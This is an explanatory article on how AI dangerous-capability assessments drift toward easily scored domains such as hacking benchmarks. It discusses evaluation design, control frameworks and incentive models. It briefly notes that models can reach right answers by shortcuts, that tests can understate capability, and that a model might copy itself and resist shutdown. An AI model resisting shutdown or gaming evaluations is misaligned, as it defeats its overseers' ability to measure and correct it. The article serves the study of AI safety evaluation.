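# Measurability bias and the streetlight effect in dangerous capability assessment

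## What is the streetlight argument about testing AI for dangerous capabilities?

Dangerous capability assessment tests whether AI models can do, or help someone do, things that could cause severe harm. AI companies test their own models before release, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test them too. Assessors divide the work into risk domains, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Proponents of the streetlight argument say that assessors concentrate testing in the domains where tasks are easy to score, such as hacking challenges and knowledge tests, regardless of how much of the risk those domains carry.

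### From threat model to decision

An assessment starts from a threat model, which is a stated causal path from a model's capability to a particular harm. It names the actor, the steps and the outcome. Without one, assessors can learn little about danger from a test of skill. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a capability as dangerous only when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. For example, a model may explain uranium enrichment well, but a would-be bomb-maker would still need centrifuges. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for testing misuse, distinguishes a dangerous capability, which is only a potential for harm, from realized harm, which also depends on where the model runs, what the user wants and what filters are applied to the output.

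Assessors cannot responsibly have a model help build a real weapon, so they usually measure a proxy, a quantity they think tracks one they cannot measure directly. For example, they use a model's answers to questions about laboratory troubleshooting as a proxy for how much it could help someone work with a pathogen. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Under these rules, every covered model goes through automated "scalable evaluations", which measure proxies, before deployment. OpenAI checks the results with "deep dives", in which experts try to misuse the model or outside groups run studies in a wet lab. Deep dives take far more resources than the automated tests.

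The results matter because they help determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level set in advance at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". The company must have safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches "High", and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

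OpenAI's model Astra went through this sequence in the summer of 2026. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests behind the final judgement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of writing attacks for known flaws. The benchmark was saturated, meaning that models do so well on it that it no longer separates them or rules anything out. The testers also worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so they built a new set of 20 recent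 flaws, on which it did much better than its predecessor. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. It delayed parts of the release, restricted access to the strongest hacking abilities and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released the model on 3 September with strengthened protections.

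The sequence worked smoothly partly because an attack on a computer either runs or fails, and anyone with the computer can see which. The streetlight argument is about domains where no such check exists.

### The drunkard's search

The name comes from a joke about a policeman who helps a drunk look for his keys under a streetlight. When the policeman asks whether he lost them there, the drunk says he lost them in the park but is looking under the streetlight because that is where the light is.

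In *Joke*, a post on the history of the anecdote, O'Toole (2013) gives a *Boston Herald* story of 24 May 1924 as the earliest known printed version. A man crawling about Copley Square at midnight tells an officer that he lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue, but is looking in the square because the light is better there. There is no mention of drink. A similar tale is told about Nasreddin, a comic figure in the folklore of many countries, who loses a ring in a dark room and looks for it in the yard because there is "much more light" outside. Tradition places Nasreddin in the thirteenth century, but the version O'Toole quotes comes from a 1989 collection, and the stories have changed a good deal in retelling, so the tale can't be assumed to be that old.

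In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on the methodology of the behavioural sciences, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan called the mistake in this story the principle of the drunkard's search, and wrote that it spoiled much of the effort in those sciences. In 1980 he listed it alongside another failing from the book, the law of the instrument, which he illustrated with a child who has just been given a hammer and decides that all sorts of things need hitting. The drunkard's mistake is now more often called the streetlight effect, which means searching where it is easiest to look instead of where the target is likely to be.

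The joke depends on the drunk knowing where he dropped the keys. The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a short blog post, distinguishes him from someone who has no idea where the lost thing is, for whom starting under the lamp is a good strategy if he is prepared to move on to the dark alley later. Assessors of AI are nearer to this second searcher, because nobody has measured how much of the expected harm from AI lies in cyberattacks and how much in, for instance, the slow manipulation of public opinion. It is therefore not foolish to begin with hacking tests. The complaint has to be that assessors stay under the lamp too long, or that they already have reason to think something lies in the dark and still do not look there.

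### The argument in premises

The parable is so vivid that people tend to accept its conclusion without asking what would make it true. Stating the argument properly requires two quantities. A domain's assessment share is the fraction of all testing effort it receives, and its risk share is the fraction of total expected harm it contributes.

1. Tests built from scorable tasks are cheaper to build and run than other tests, and their results are easier to defend.
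2. Assessors respond to this: other things being equal, they put more effort where such tests are available.
3. How easily assessors can score a domain is not closely tied to its risk share.
4. Therefore assessment share departs from risk share, in favour of the domains that are easy to score.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. A study of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than without it, takes more work than an automated benchmark. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects what developers' safety frameworks require of such studies for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The users must be non-experts, the help must be enough for reliable production and deployment of a weapon, and the improvement must be both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Researchers therefore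 have to recruit people, let some of them plan with the model and others without it, and get specialists to grade the plans. Some evaluations are also easier to defend than others. In a forum post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo puts the possibility of rigorous measurement first among four criteria for judging a proposed evaluation. By that standard, a reviewer would accept a hacking score but ask for changes to a test of manipulation.

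The support for premise 2 is mostly testimony. Reiter (2025), in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, complains that people who work on language models seem fixated on benchmarks that are easy to run and that measure easy things. But Reiter is writing about whether models are useful to their users, and people who test for catastrophe may have stronger reasons to measure what is difficult. The premise is plausible on general grounds (economists have formal models in which workers neglect whatever their employer cannot measure), but we can't tell from this how strong the effect is.

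Premise 3 is the one most open to attack. If danger were greatest where scoring is easiest, assessors would already be looking in the right place. There is some reason to suspect such a link. CSIS observes that AI training favours skills that are easy to validate, such as coding, and gives this as one reason why cyber threats have become real sooner than others. Automatic marking helps developers as well as assessors, because it lets them train a model on a great many hacking tasks. But the link should be weak wherever harm depends less on a trained skill than on reach, trust or repetition.

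Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion describes a mismatch without showing that anyone has made a mistake. Suppose two domains each carry half the risk, but one gets nine tenths of the testing. If another test in the neglected domain would be very expensive and produce no useful information, moving money there would be a waste and the uneven split would be right. To criticize the mismatch, the critic has to show measurability bias, meaning that a domain gets more or less assessment because of how easily assessors can score it, beyond what the usefulness of the results justifies. That is a stronger claim than the four steps establish, and it needs evidence about what assessors would have learned from the missing tests.

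### Three separate claims

When people apply the streetlight argument to AI, they may mean that assessors test the wrong domains, test the wrong things within a domain, or read too much into the results. A company could divide its effort perfectly between domains and still use a quiz when it needed a laboratory study. It could also choose excellent tests and then draw conclusions that no test could support.

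The premises above describe a bias between domains. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make a similar argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that a policy which waits for evidence will neglect some problems simply because they are hard to study. In their example of social prejudice, developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, but subtler associations persist in how it describes people. The concern is greatest for diffuse harm, which is spread over so many people, interactions or years that no single event or output constitutes it. To test the claim, researchers could count tests and spending in each domain and compare them with risk estimates that don't derive from those tests. A mismatch would not be enough, because something other than ease of scoring might have caused it. It would be stronger evidence if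 effort in a domain increased after the domain got its first easy-to-run test, while estimates of the danger stayed the same. OpenAI's rules for selecting risks are also relevant, because they require that a risk be measurable.

A different bias occurs within a domain, when assessors choose the right subject but test the part of it that is easy to mark. The abstract of a PhilTechTalks philosophy talk, *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, uses the term in this sense. The speaker objects to questionnaires that ask a language model what it would do in hypothetical situations, because an agent built on the same model that can use tools and take real actions may behave quite differently. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The best evidence would come from giving the same models both the proxy test and a test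 closer to the harm.

Two biology studies allow a rough comparison. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure. The two studies measured different things, and a null result does not prove that the effect is zero. Still, the written task was easier to run and gave the more alarming result, which suggests that a convenient proxy can overstate a danger as well as miss one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes a similar inflation in multiple-choice tests, where models can reach the right answer by shortcuts.

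Over-reading happens after the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success proves a capability is present, but a failure proves very little. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and prompts, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts, so the original score was far below what the model could do. OpenAI accepts the point in principle and treats its results as a lower bound. Yet under the same rules, if a model stays below the set scores on the automated tests, the advisory group may conclude that it lacks High capability and recommend nothing further. To find out whether over-reading occurs in such decisions, one would compare what a release document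 concludes with what the tests behind it could have detected, then check whether later testing or real incidents overturned the conclusion.

One review is relevant to all three claims. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 covered only known risks with predetermined triggers, 166 relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, and only 72 documented their blind spots. But many of these benchmarks deal with toxic language or prejudice, so the figures describe safety benchmarks in general and are only indirect evidence about tests for weapons or cyberattack capabilities.

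### Goodhart's law and the McNamara fallacy

The streetlight effect concerns where people look, which is a separate problem from Goodhart's law. That law began as an observation about economic policy, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) states it as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer who tunes a model to a safety benchmark can therefore ruin the benchmark even if it covered exactly the right danger.

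The McNamara fallacy, named after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, is the mistake of treating whatever nobody has measured as unimportant. An assessor who tests only for capabilities that are easy to measure can avoid this mistake by stating in the final report that other capabilities remain unexamined.

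## Why are some dangers easier to turn into a scored test than others?

Before assessors can score a danger, they must choose a proxy for it, a step that social scientists call operationalisation. This step can go wrong in simple ways. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) mentions a test of harmful stereotyping that measured how strongly a language model associated certain pairs of words. Some pairs, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", were harmless, so a high score did not necessarily indicate prejudice.

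Six properties make this step easier. A danger is easy to score when:

1. A machine can check the answer. Nobody has to pay experts to grade it, and two assessors will get the same result.
2. The task is short, so assessors can repeat it. If a model succeeds half the time, ten attempts give a success rate with a standard error of 16 percentage points, and a thousand attempts bring that below 2.
3. The model is the only actor, so the result does not depend on how anyone else reacts.
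4. People have already done the task, which lets assessors compare the model with a novice or an expert.
5. The harm, or something close to it, is visible in the model's own output.
6. Assessors can run the test legally and without hurting anyone.

A test without visible harm can still be cheap, quick and repeatable, but its score is weak evidence of danger.

### Four cases

| | Capture-the-flag hacking task | Multiple-choice virology question | Persuasion experiment | Concentration of power |
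|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine can check the answer | Yes | Yes | Partly: software records opinions, but people must judge whether a change is harmful | No |
| Short task | Usually | Yes | One conversation is short, lasting effects are not | No, it may take years |
| Model is the only actor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Human baseline | Yes, from hacking contests | Yes, if virologists answer the same questions | Yes, but it takes more participants | Only historical cases |
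| Harm visible in the output | Mostly, as a working attack | No, only knowledge | No, the effect is in the listener | No |
| Legal and ethical to run | Yes, on the assessor's own machines | Yes | Only with consent, and not on every topic | Not for the real thing |

In a capture-the-flag task, the assessor hides a string of characters, the flag, on a computer that the model has to break into. A program checks whether the string the model returns matches the flag, and a lucky guess is practically impossible. One trial takes minutes or hours of computing. An expert has to build each challenge, but only once, and hackers have held such contests since the 1990s, so assessors already had a stock of challenges and records of how people did on them. Inferring harm from the score requires assuming that the flaw the model exploited resembles those in systems that matter, that no defender notices the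 intrusion, and that an attacker who gets in can do serious damage. Testing Astra on a hardened browser and operating system let OpenAI rely less on the first assumption.

A virology question is cheaper still. Each trial takes seconds, and the model scores if it picks the same option as the experts who wrote the key. Most of the expense is paying virologists to write and check the questions. But linking a correct answer to real danger takes a longer chain of assumptions. OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A correct answer about a laboratory procedure provides one piece of information at one stage. It matters only if the would-be attacker lacked that information, couldn't find it elsewhere, and could both use it at a bench and complete the other stages. Developers can check some of these assumptions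 with more expensive tests. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports tests ranging from knowledge questions and long written virology tasks to uplift trials on acquiring a biological weapon and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model.

To test persuasion, assessors need someone to persuade. In a common design, participants rate how far they agree with a statement, talk to the model about it, and rate it again, while a control group talks about something else. The score is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the control group. The computing is cheap, but every trial uses up a person whom the researchers have to recruit and pay. The number of people also rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5% risk of a false alarm, needs roughly

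n ≈ 16 / d²

people in each group, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 takes about 400 people per group, and an effect of 0.02 takes about 40,000. The smaller effect could still do more damage, if the model talks to hundreds of millions of people. And the score supports a conclusion about harm only if the ratings reflect real beliefs, the change lasts, it alters what people do, and it would also occur in people whom nobody paid to listen. Even then, a model that wins people over with good arguments can get the same score as one that misleads them.

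Illegitimate concentration of power means that a person or small group gains control that law and consent would not give them. For instance, a head of government might replace officials who would refuse an unlawful order with AI agents that obey. Assessors could ask a model to help plan this and count how often it refuses, at a few cents a trial. But a refusal rate measures the model's willingness to help, not how much power anyone would gain from the help. Assessors could also run a war game in which former officials play the courts, the army and the press, but that might take a group of experts several days and would produce one result that depends heavily on the designers' assumptions. Estimating harm from either result requires assuming how real institutions would respond over months or years, which is most of what the assessors wanted to find out. People would also disagree about what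 counts as success, since an emergency decree that is lawful under one constitution may be a coup under another.

### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

Testing gets harder across these cases as the harm moves further from the model. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a framework that helps explain why. They took the idea from safety engineering, where an older approach examined each component separately and treated the sum of the results as an assessment of the whole. That works for a contained industrial process, but not where software and people interact freely. The framework therefore divides evaluation into three layers according to what the assessor examines. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, the human interaction layer covers the people who use the system or come across its output, and the systemic impact layer covers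 the society, economy or natural environment around them.

Their example of dangerous information covers all three layers. At the capability layer, an assessor checks whether the model can output harmful biological information. At the human interaction layer, the assessor might measure how likely people are to unknowingly follow instructions for a dangerous compound, or how hard it is for them to misuse the model deliberately. At the systemic layer, researchers might model how a new biological hazard based on such information would spread.

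A layer is therefore distinct from a risk domain. When people call biology easy to test and manipulation hard, they are partly comparing a quiz on biology with an experiment on manipulation. An assessor could quickly and cheaply test persuasion at the capability layer by asking raters how convincing the model's arguments look. This would be a poor test because the danger is that listeners change their minds, which the ratings don't measure. By contrast, a working attack on a computer is already close to the harm itself.

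Evaluation at the human interaction layer always requires human participants, according to Weidinger and colleagues, who in 2023 thought methods for simulating participants were too immature to rely on. It also has to account for context, because people use systems in ways the designers did not intend, and findings about one application often do not carry over to another. Some effects, such as growing isolation, may appear only after frequent use, so researchers have to follow people for longer. Tightly controlled experiments are better at identifying causes, but their results may not hold in ordinary life. AI developers may also lack staff who can design such experiments and review their ethics.

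At the systemic layer, researchers usually have only one society to study and no unaffected one to compare it with. They can run a pilot in a single hospital, but the result may not hold elsewhere, and effects found in a small trial can disappear when everyone adopts the technology. For example, a tool that helps a few job applicants stand out will stop doing so once every applicant uses it. After a wide release, researchers can track employment or public trust, but many other things change at the same time, and the evidence comes too late to guide the release. Forecasts are available earlier, but they depend heavily on choices such as how the forecaster defines a capability.

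Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, similarly distinguish a system's immediate outputs from the longer-term consequences of its use. Benchmarks can measure how often a system gives the most accurate answer, but researchers have to study people at work to find out whether AI assistants improve the quality of their work. They add that most benchmarks for generative AI score single questions and answers, which misses whatever develops over a conversation.

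Neither paper compares budgets, and the cost does not always rise from one layer to the next. A company that already holds its users' conversations can search them cheaply for signs of harm. This gives it evidence about human interaction, but without a comparison group it will rarely learn what caused the patterns it finds. A capability test against well-defended software, however, can take a lot of expert work.

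### When the answers are secret

Nuclear weapons have many of the properties that make a danger easy to turn into a scored test. Physics determines whether a design works, specialists can check a calculation, and weapons laboratories have decades of human work to compare with an AI model's. But hardly anyone who tests AI models is allowed to see the correct answers.

In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI noted that basic information about weapon design is public, but that much of what it takes to build a working weapon is classified. It concluded that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". It also cited the resources such work requires. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting that framework by August 2026. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance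 Framework*, a separate document for meeting Californian and European law, has almost the same sentence about nuclear weapons development.

A company can get around the problem by bringing in people who have clearance. Anthropic says that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes the risk hard for a private company to evaluate alone. From April 2024 it worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, whose staff tried to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Firstpost reported that the company had disclosed no findings because of the nature of the work. Outsiders could therefore learn that the tests had taken place but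 not how the model did, and a count of published results would have included no nuclear tests.

The NNSA later shared part of what it knew by giving Anthropic a list of warning signs, written at a classification level the company was allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency could not hand over its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. It caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about three quarters of the prompts were worrying ones, far more than one would expect among real users. In actual use the classifier did raise false alarms, over conversations about events in the Middle East. Anthropic says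 it corrected these with a second step that reviewed flagged conversations together. Because the exercise tested only the classifier, outsiders cannot learn from it how much the model itself could help someone build a bomb.

### Is it only a matter of money?

"Hard to measure" often means that nobody has paid for the measurement yet. Hacking is easy to score partly because contest organisers had already built challenges for their own purposes. Weidinger and colleagues describe the gaps they found as tractable. Even measuring the very small persuasion effect is mainly a matter of recruiting enough people. At ten dollars each, 80,000 participants would cost $800,000, which is a lot for a university laboratory but not for a company that trains frontier models. The streetlight complaint fits cases like these best, because assessors already know how to run the better test and lack only the funds,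 but can still choose the cheaper one.

Other dangers are hard to test because it is unclear what should be measured. If two competent, well-funded teams set out to measure a model's hacking ability, they would build different challenges but agree about what counts as breaking in. If they set out to measure how far a model contributes to illegitimate power, they might well measure different things, and neither result would settle who was right. Technical capabilities can have this problem too. OpenAI keeps a list of capabilities for further research, some of which "need more research and threat modeling before they can be rigorously measured". One of them is a model's ability to survive and copy itself while resisting shutdown. Funding can support work on such concepts but can't guarantee that it will succeed. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of human welfare, which is hard to measure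 because it is hard to define, and philosophers and economists have long worked on defining it. Assessors who run no test in such a domain have no good test to run, though funders who never support the conceptual work may share the blame for the gap.

When access to a test is restricted, researchers need permission, and more funding can't replace it. Anthropic could not have run the NNSA's tests by itself on any budget. Ethics can rule out a test as firmly as secrecy can, since no responsible review board would let researchers try to radicalise volunteers. Access also depends on who the researchers are, because a developer can study its own users' conversations but outsiders usually can't.

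Testing for manipulation faces all three obstacles: large samples cost money, nobody has settled where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and the most harmful forms are off limits to experimenters. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" because the area is so new, and thinks monitoring after release may suit it better than testing beforehand. More spending would therefore solve only part of the problem. It could pay for precise estimates of how far a model shifts the opinions of consenting adults on fairly harmless topics.

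## How could ease of measurement draw effort away from larger risks?

If a risk's share of assessment effort differs from its share of total risk, that does not by itself show bias, because the best split also depends on how much another test would reveal. A small model makes this precise and gives a standard for judging real allocations.

### What an unbiased assessor would do

Let H_i be the expected harm in domain i. Suppose that x units of testing effort reveal a share of it equal to

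1 − exp(−k_i · x)

early enough for someone to prevent that part. The constant k_i is the productivity of testing in that domain. Returns diminish, because each unit reveals the same fraction of whatever is still hidden. With a fixed budget, the best split is the one at which a little more effort would reveal equally much in every domain that gets any. The amount it reveals in domain i, per unit of effort, is

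H_i · k_i · exp(−k_i · x_i).

Take a budget of 10 units and two domains with invented numbers. In the crisp domain, where tests are easy to score, H is 20 and k is 0.5, so the first unit reveals 39% of the danger. In the diffuse domain H is 80 and k is 0.05, so the first unit reveals 5%. If x is the effort in the crisp domain, the best split satisfies

10 · exp(−0.5x) = 4 · exp(−0.05(10 − x)),

which gives about 2.6 units to the crisp domain and 7.4 to the diffuse one. That is fairly close to their shares of the risk. But if the diffuse k falls to 0.01, the crisp domain should get about 5.1 units, more than half the effort, although it holds only a fifth of the risk.

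The table gives the harm revealed, out of a total of 100, under four ways of splitting the budget.

| Units to crisp / diffuse | Diffuse k = 0.05 | Diffuse k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 / 1 | 23.7 | 20.6 |
| 5.1 / 4.9 | 35.8 | 22.3 |
| 2.6 / 7.4 | 39.3 | 20.3 |
| 2 / 8 (same as risk shares) | 39.0 | 18.8 |

Critics of AI testing complain about splits like the nine-to-one in the first row. If the diffuse k is 0.05, that split misses 40% of what the assessor could have found. If k is 0.01, it misses only 8% and does better than matching effort to risk. To judge such a split, a critic who knew the true risk shares would still need some idea of k, which is harder to estimate the less anyone has tried to test the domain.

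With a diffuse k of 0.05, an assessor who has less than 1.8 units should spend them all on the crisp domain, but ten of every eleven units beyond that should go to the diffuse one. Similarly, a searcher with no idea where the keys are should start under the lamp and then move on. If an assessor's budget has grown several times over and the new money still goes to hacking tests, that is therefore more suspicious than a lopsided total. But developers have to test every new model again, so effort per model may have grown much less than total spending.

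The model also assumes that H is known and that someone can act on whatever the tests reveal. But a company might be able to respond to a hacking result with safeguards, while nobody could do anything about a slow drift in public opinion. In that case, H should count only the harm that a finding would help prevent.

How much differences in k matter depends on how much the risks differ in size. Effective altruists, who try to direct money to where it does the most good, use a related calculation. The forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* estimates the value of an extra dollar by multiplying a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness. It estimates that tractability varies by only two or three orders of magnitude, whereas the importance scale used by the careers charity 80,000 Hours covers eight. If risk domains varied that much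 in size, size would usually outweigh ease. But developers choose domains for testing because the possible harm is already very large, so the sizes may differ much less, and a hundredfold difference in k would then be enough to decide how effort is split.

### Rewards for the measured task

The assessor in this model wants only to find danger, but a real assessor also has managers and funders, who can't observe how much danger remains hidden and have to judge the work by what they can see. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an employer can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

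In the model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, and the strain of the work depends on the total attention given to both. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured output, so the worker moves attention to whichever task pays more for an extra hour. A task that the employer cannot measure earns no bonus, so any bonus on the other task draws attention away from it. If the worker can switch freely, the unmeasured task gets no attention.

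Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a homeowner hiring a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not how carefully he works, and the job is worthless without care. They show that the best contract then pays a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if punctuality is valuable and the contractor doesn't mind risk. This result assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and that, up to that point, they don't mind how they divide their time, so they will follow instructions.

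Where the worker cannot switch so freely, some bonus may be worth paying. If the employer can measure the first task exactly, the best bonus per hour is

B₁ − s · B₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of another hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and s is the number of hours the unmeasured task loses for each hour the measured one gains. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 12 and s is one half, the employer should pay 4 instead of 10. If s · B₂ is greater than B₁, the employer should actually discourage the measured task. But s can also be negative, because work on one task may make the other easier, and then the bonus should be higher than 10.

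In the multitask model, the employer measures the worker's performance, whereas an AI test measures the AI's. The two are connected if a team with a scorable test has more to show for its year. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a 2026 proposal for measuring how much AI helps people do harm, gives some support for this. It reports that major labs often publish benchmark results when they release models and present them as indicators of safety progress. A team that has spent the same year working out what manipulation is may have nothing to put in the release document. If bonuses, promotions or grants depend on such visible output, the multitask model predicts that people will drift towards quizzes and tests of hacking ability, even if everyone involved thinks manipulation is the greater danger.

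The strength of the drift depends on s. Salaries for different domains come out of one budget, which makes s positive. But software that lets a model work through a long task on its own is useful for testing many capabilities, so building it for hacking tests could lower s by reducing the work needed for other tests. People who join a safety team also often care about the outcome, and in the model that kind of motivation allows a fixed wage to work.

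Holmstrom and Milgrom cite empirical evidence about how firms set pay. In one study of electronics companies, the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent representatives was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. These patterns fit the theory, but they don't measure how much effort workers divert when an employer sets the wrong incentives.

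Their analysis also suggests that an employer who can divide the work between two people should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, with strong incentives only for the first. A testing organisation would therefore assign the domains that are hard to score to a separate team with secure funding, which would not be expected to produce a number at each release.

### When a promising find stops the search

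Searchers can also neglect options they know little about when nobody is misdirecting them. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) shows how accurate information about one option can make a whole group search less.

In the model, several people each choose one of several projects, which may have a low, medium or high value. After the first round, everyone learns the value of the chosen projects and chooses again. Two people who pick the same project both receive its full value. With no information at the start, they spread out over the projects, and in the second round they all take the best one found. But if someone reveals a medium project before the first round, each person has to decide whether to give up its known value to explore.

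In the paper's numerical example, five people face five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15, so an unknown project is worth 3.6 on average. Suppose they learn that one project is worth 6. Anyone who explores instead of taking it loses 2.4 on average in the first round and has a 20% chance of gaining an extra 9 in the second, which is worth 1.8. Each person therefore does better on average by not exploring, so all five take the 6 twice and earn 12 each. If they hadn't known any project's value, they would have had a 67% chance of finding one worth 15, and each would have earned 14.6 on average.

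The group does worse even though every member is rational, because each member deciding whether to explore ignores the benefit to the other four. The effect occurs only when the high payoff is neither too common nor too rare. If it is common, individuals will look for it anyway, and if it is very rare, the group is right to stay with the medium project.

The researchers tested the model in December 2024 with 180 participants recruited through a laboratory in Vienna. Groups of five searched for gems in five mountains over 720 rounds. Each mountain had a 60% chance of holding a topaz, the least valuable gem, and a 20% chance each of a ruby or a diamond. When the researchers revealed a ruby at the start, the share of unknown mountains that groups explored was 38.6 percentage points lower than when groups were told nothing. These groups also earned about 5% less and, in rounds with a diamond,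 were 56% less likely to find it. Revealing a topaz made no significant difference.

Competition weakened the effect. When a mountain paid nothing once more than three people had chosen it, revealing a ruby no longer lowered earnings, though groups still explored less. When only one person could profit from each mountain, the effect disappeared.

Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. They used a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease, and classified 5,519 diseases by the best gene that scientists had found by 2000. According to the abstract, diseases with a promising but second-rate gene were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough afterwards than diseases whose early candidates had all looked poor. The basic regression in the body of the paper shows smaller effects in the same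 direction, with a difference of 11 points and a delay of 1.7 years instead of the 2.8 given in the introduction. The introduction refers to 3,864 diseases, so the two sets of figures may come from different samples.

Two diseases illustrate the pattern. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of HDL cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. They didn't identify the real cause, another gene, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, produced only weak leads, so scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991. Researchers had published a similar number of papers on each disease.

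Diseases with second-rate early finds may simply have been harder. To account for this, the researchers used the fact that a human gene is cheaper to study if laboratory mice have a version of it. Such genes appeared in publications 2.6 years earlier on average, and scientists were about 27% more likely to have explored them before 2000. For some diseases, the genes shared with mice happen to include many second-rate candidates, so convenience alone makes a second-rate early find more likely. Breakthroughs were again less likely and slower for these diseases. This does not fully rule out differences in difficulty, because a disease with many second-rate candidates may also have fewer first-rate ones. But among diseases with a breakthrough by 2019, those with a second-rate early find still waited longer for it.

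The study's mouse result comes closest to the streetlight argument about AI, since it shows scientists starting with what was cheap to study. In the main model, by contrast, all projects cost the same to explore, and people crowd onto one because they know it is fairly valuable. In AI testing, this would mean assessors leave other domains for one with a moderately alarming result, and move elsewhere after a reassuring one. If assessors kept adding tests to a domain after several reassuring results, the model would not explain it, but ease of scoring might.

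Searching for dangers also differs from searching for prizes because finding one danger does not make up for missing another. Protecting computers against a hacking model does nothing to stop a different model from manipulating voters. In the experiment, groups needed only one good gem, and a ruby was valuable enough that they lost only 5% of their earnings. For an assessor, the 56% fall in the chance of finding the diamond is closer to the relevant figure.

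The incentive to explore may also be weaker for dangers than it was in the experiment. Once one company has published a way of testing for manipulation, its rivals can use it without paying to develop it, much as participants in the experiment profited from each other's discoveries. But a participant who found a diamond also earned its full value, whereas a company that discovers a new danger in its own model may have to pay for safeguards or delay a release. Independent researchers don't face those consequences and can build a reputation by finding a danger first. In the genetics study, the effect was absent for the diseases with the most investigators, so more outside assessors might help.

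### Selection and flinching

Alignment research, a neighbouring field, tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the researcher John Wentworth argues that most of this work is an example of the streetlight effect, because it tackles problems that are easy and neglects those on which human survival is likely to depend.

One way is by affecting which researchers stay in the field. Suppose two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice works on getting an AI to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors that humans would use to check. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves into policy work. Bob works on having AIs debate each other, produces some small, tangible results, and stays. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress, but not whether it matters.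 Over time the field fills up with people who, like Bob, work on problems where progress is easy to see.

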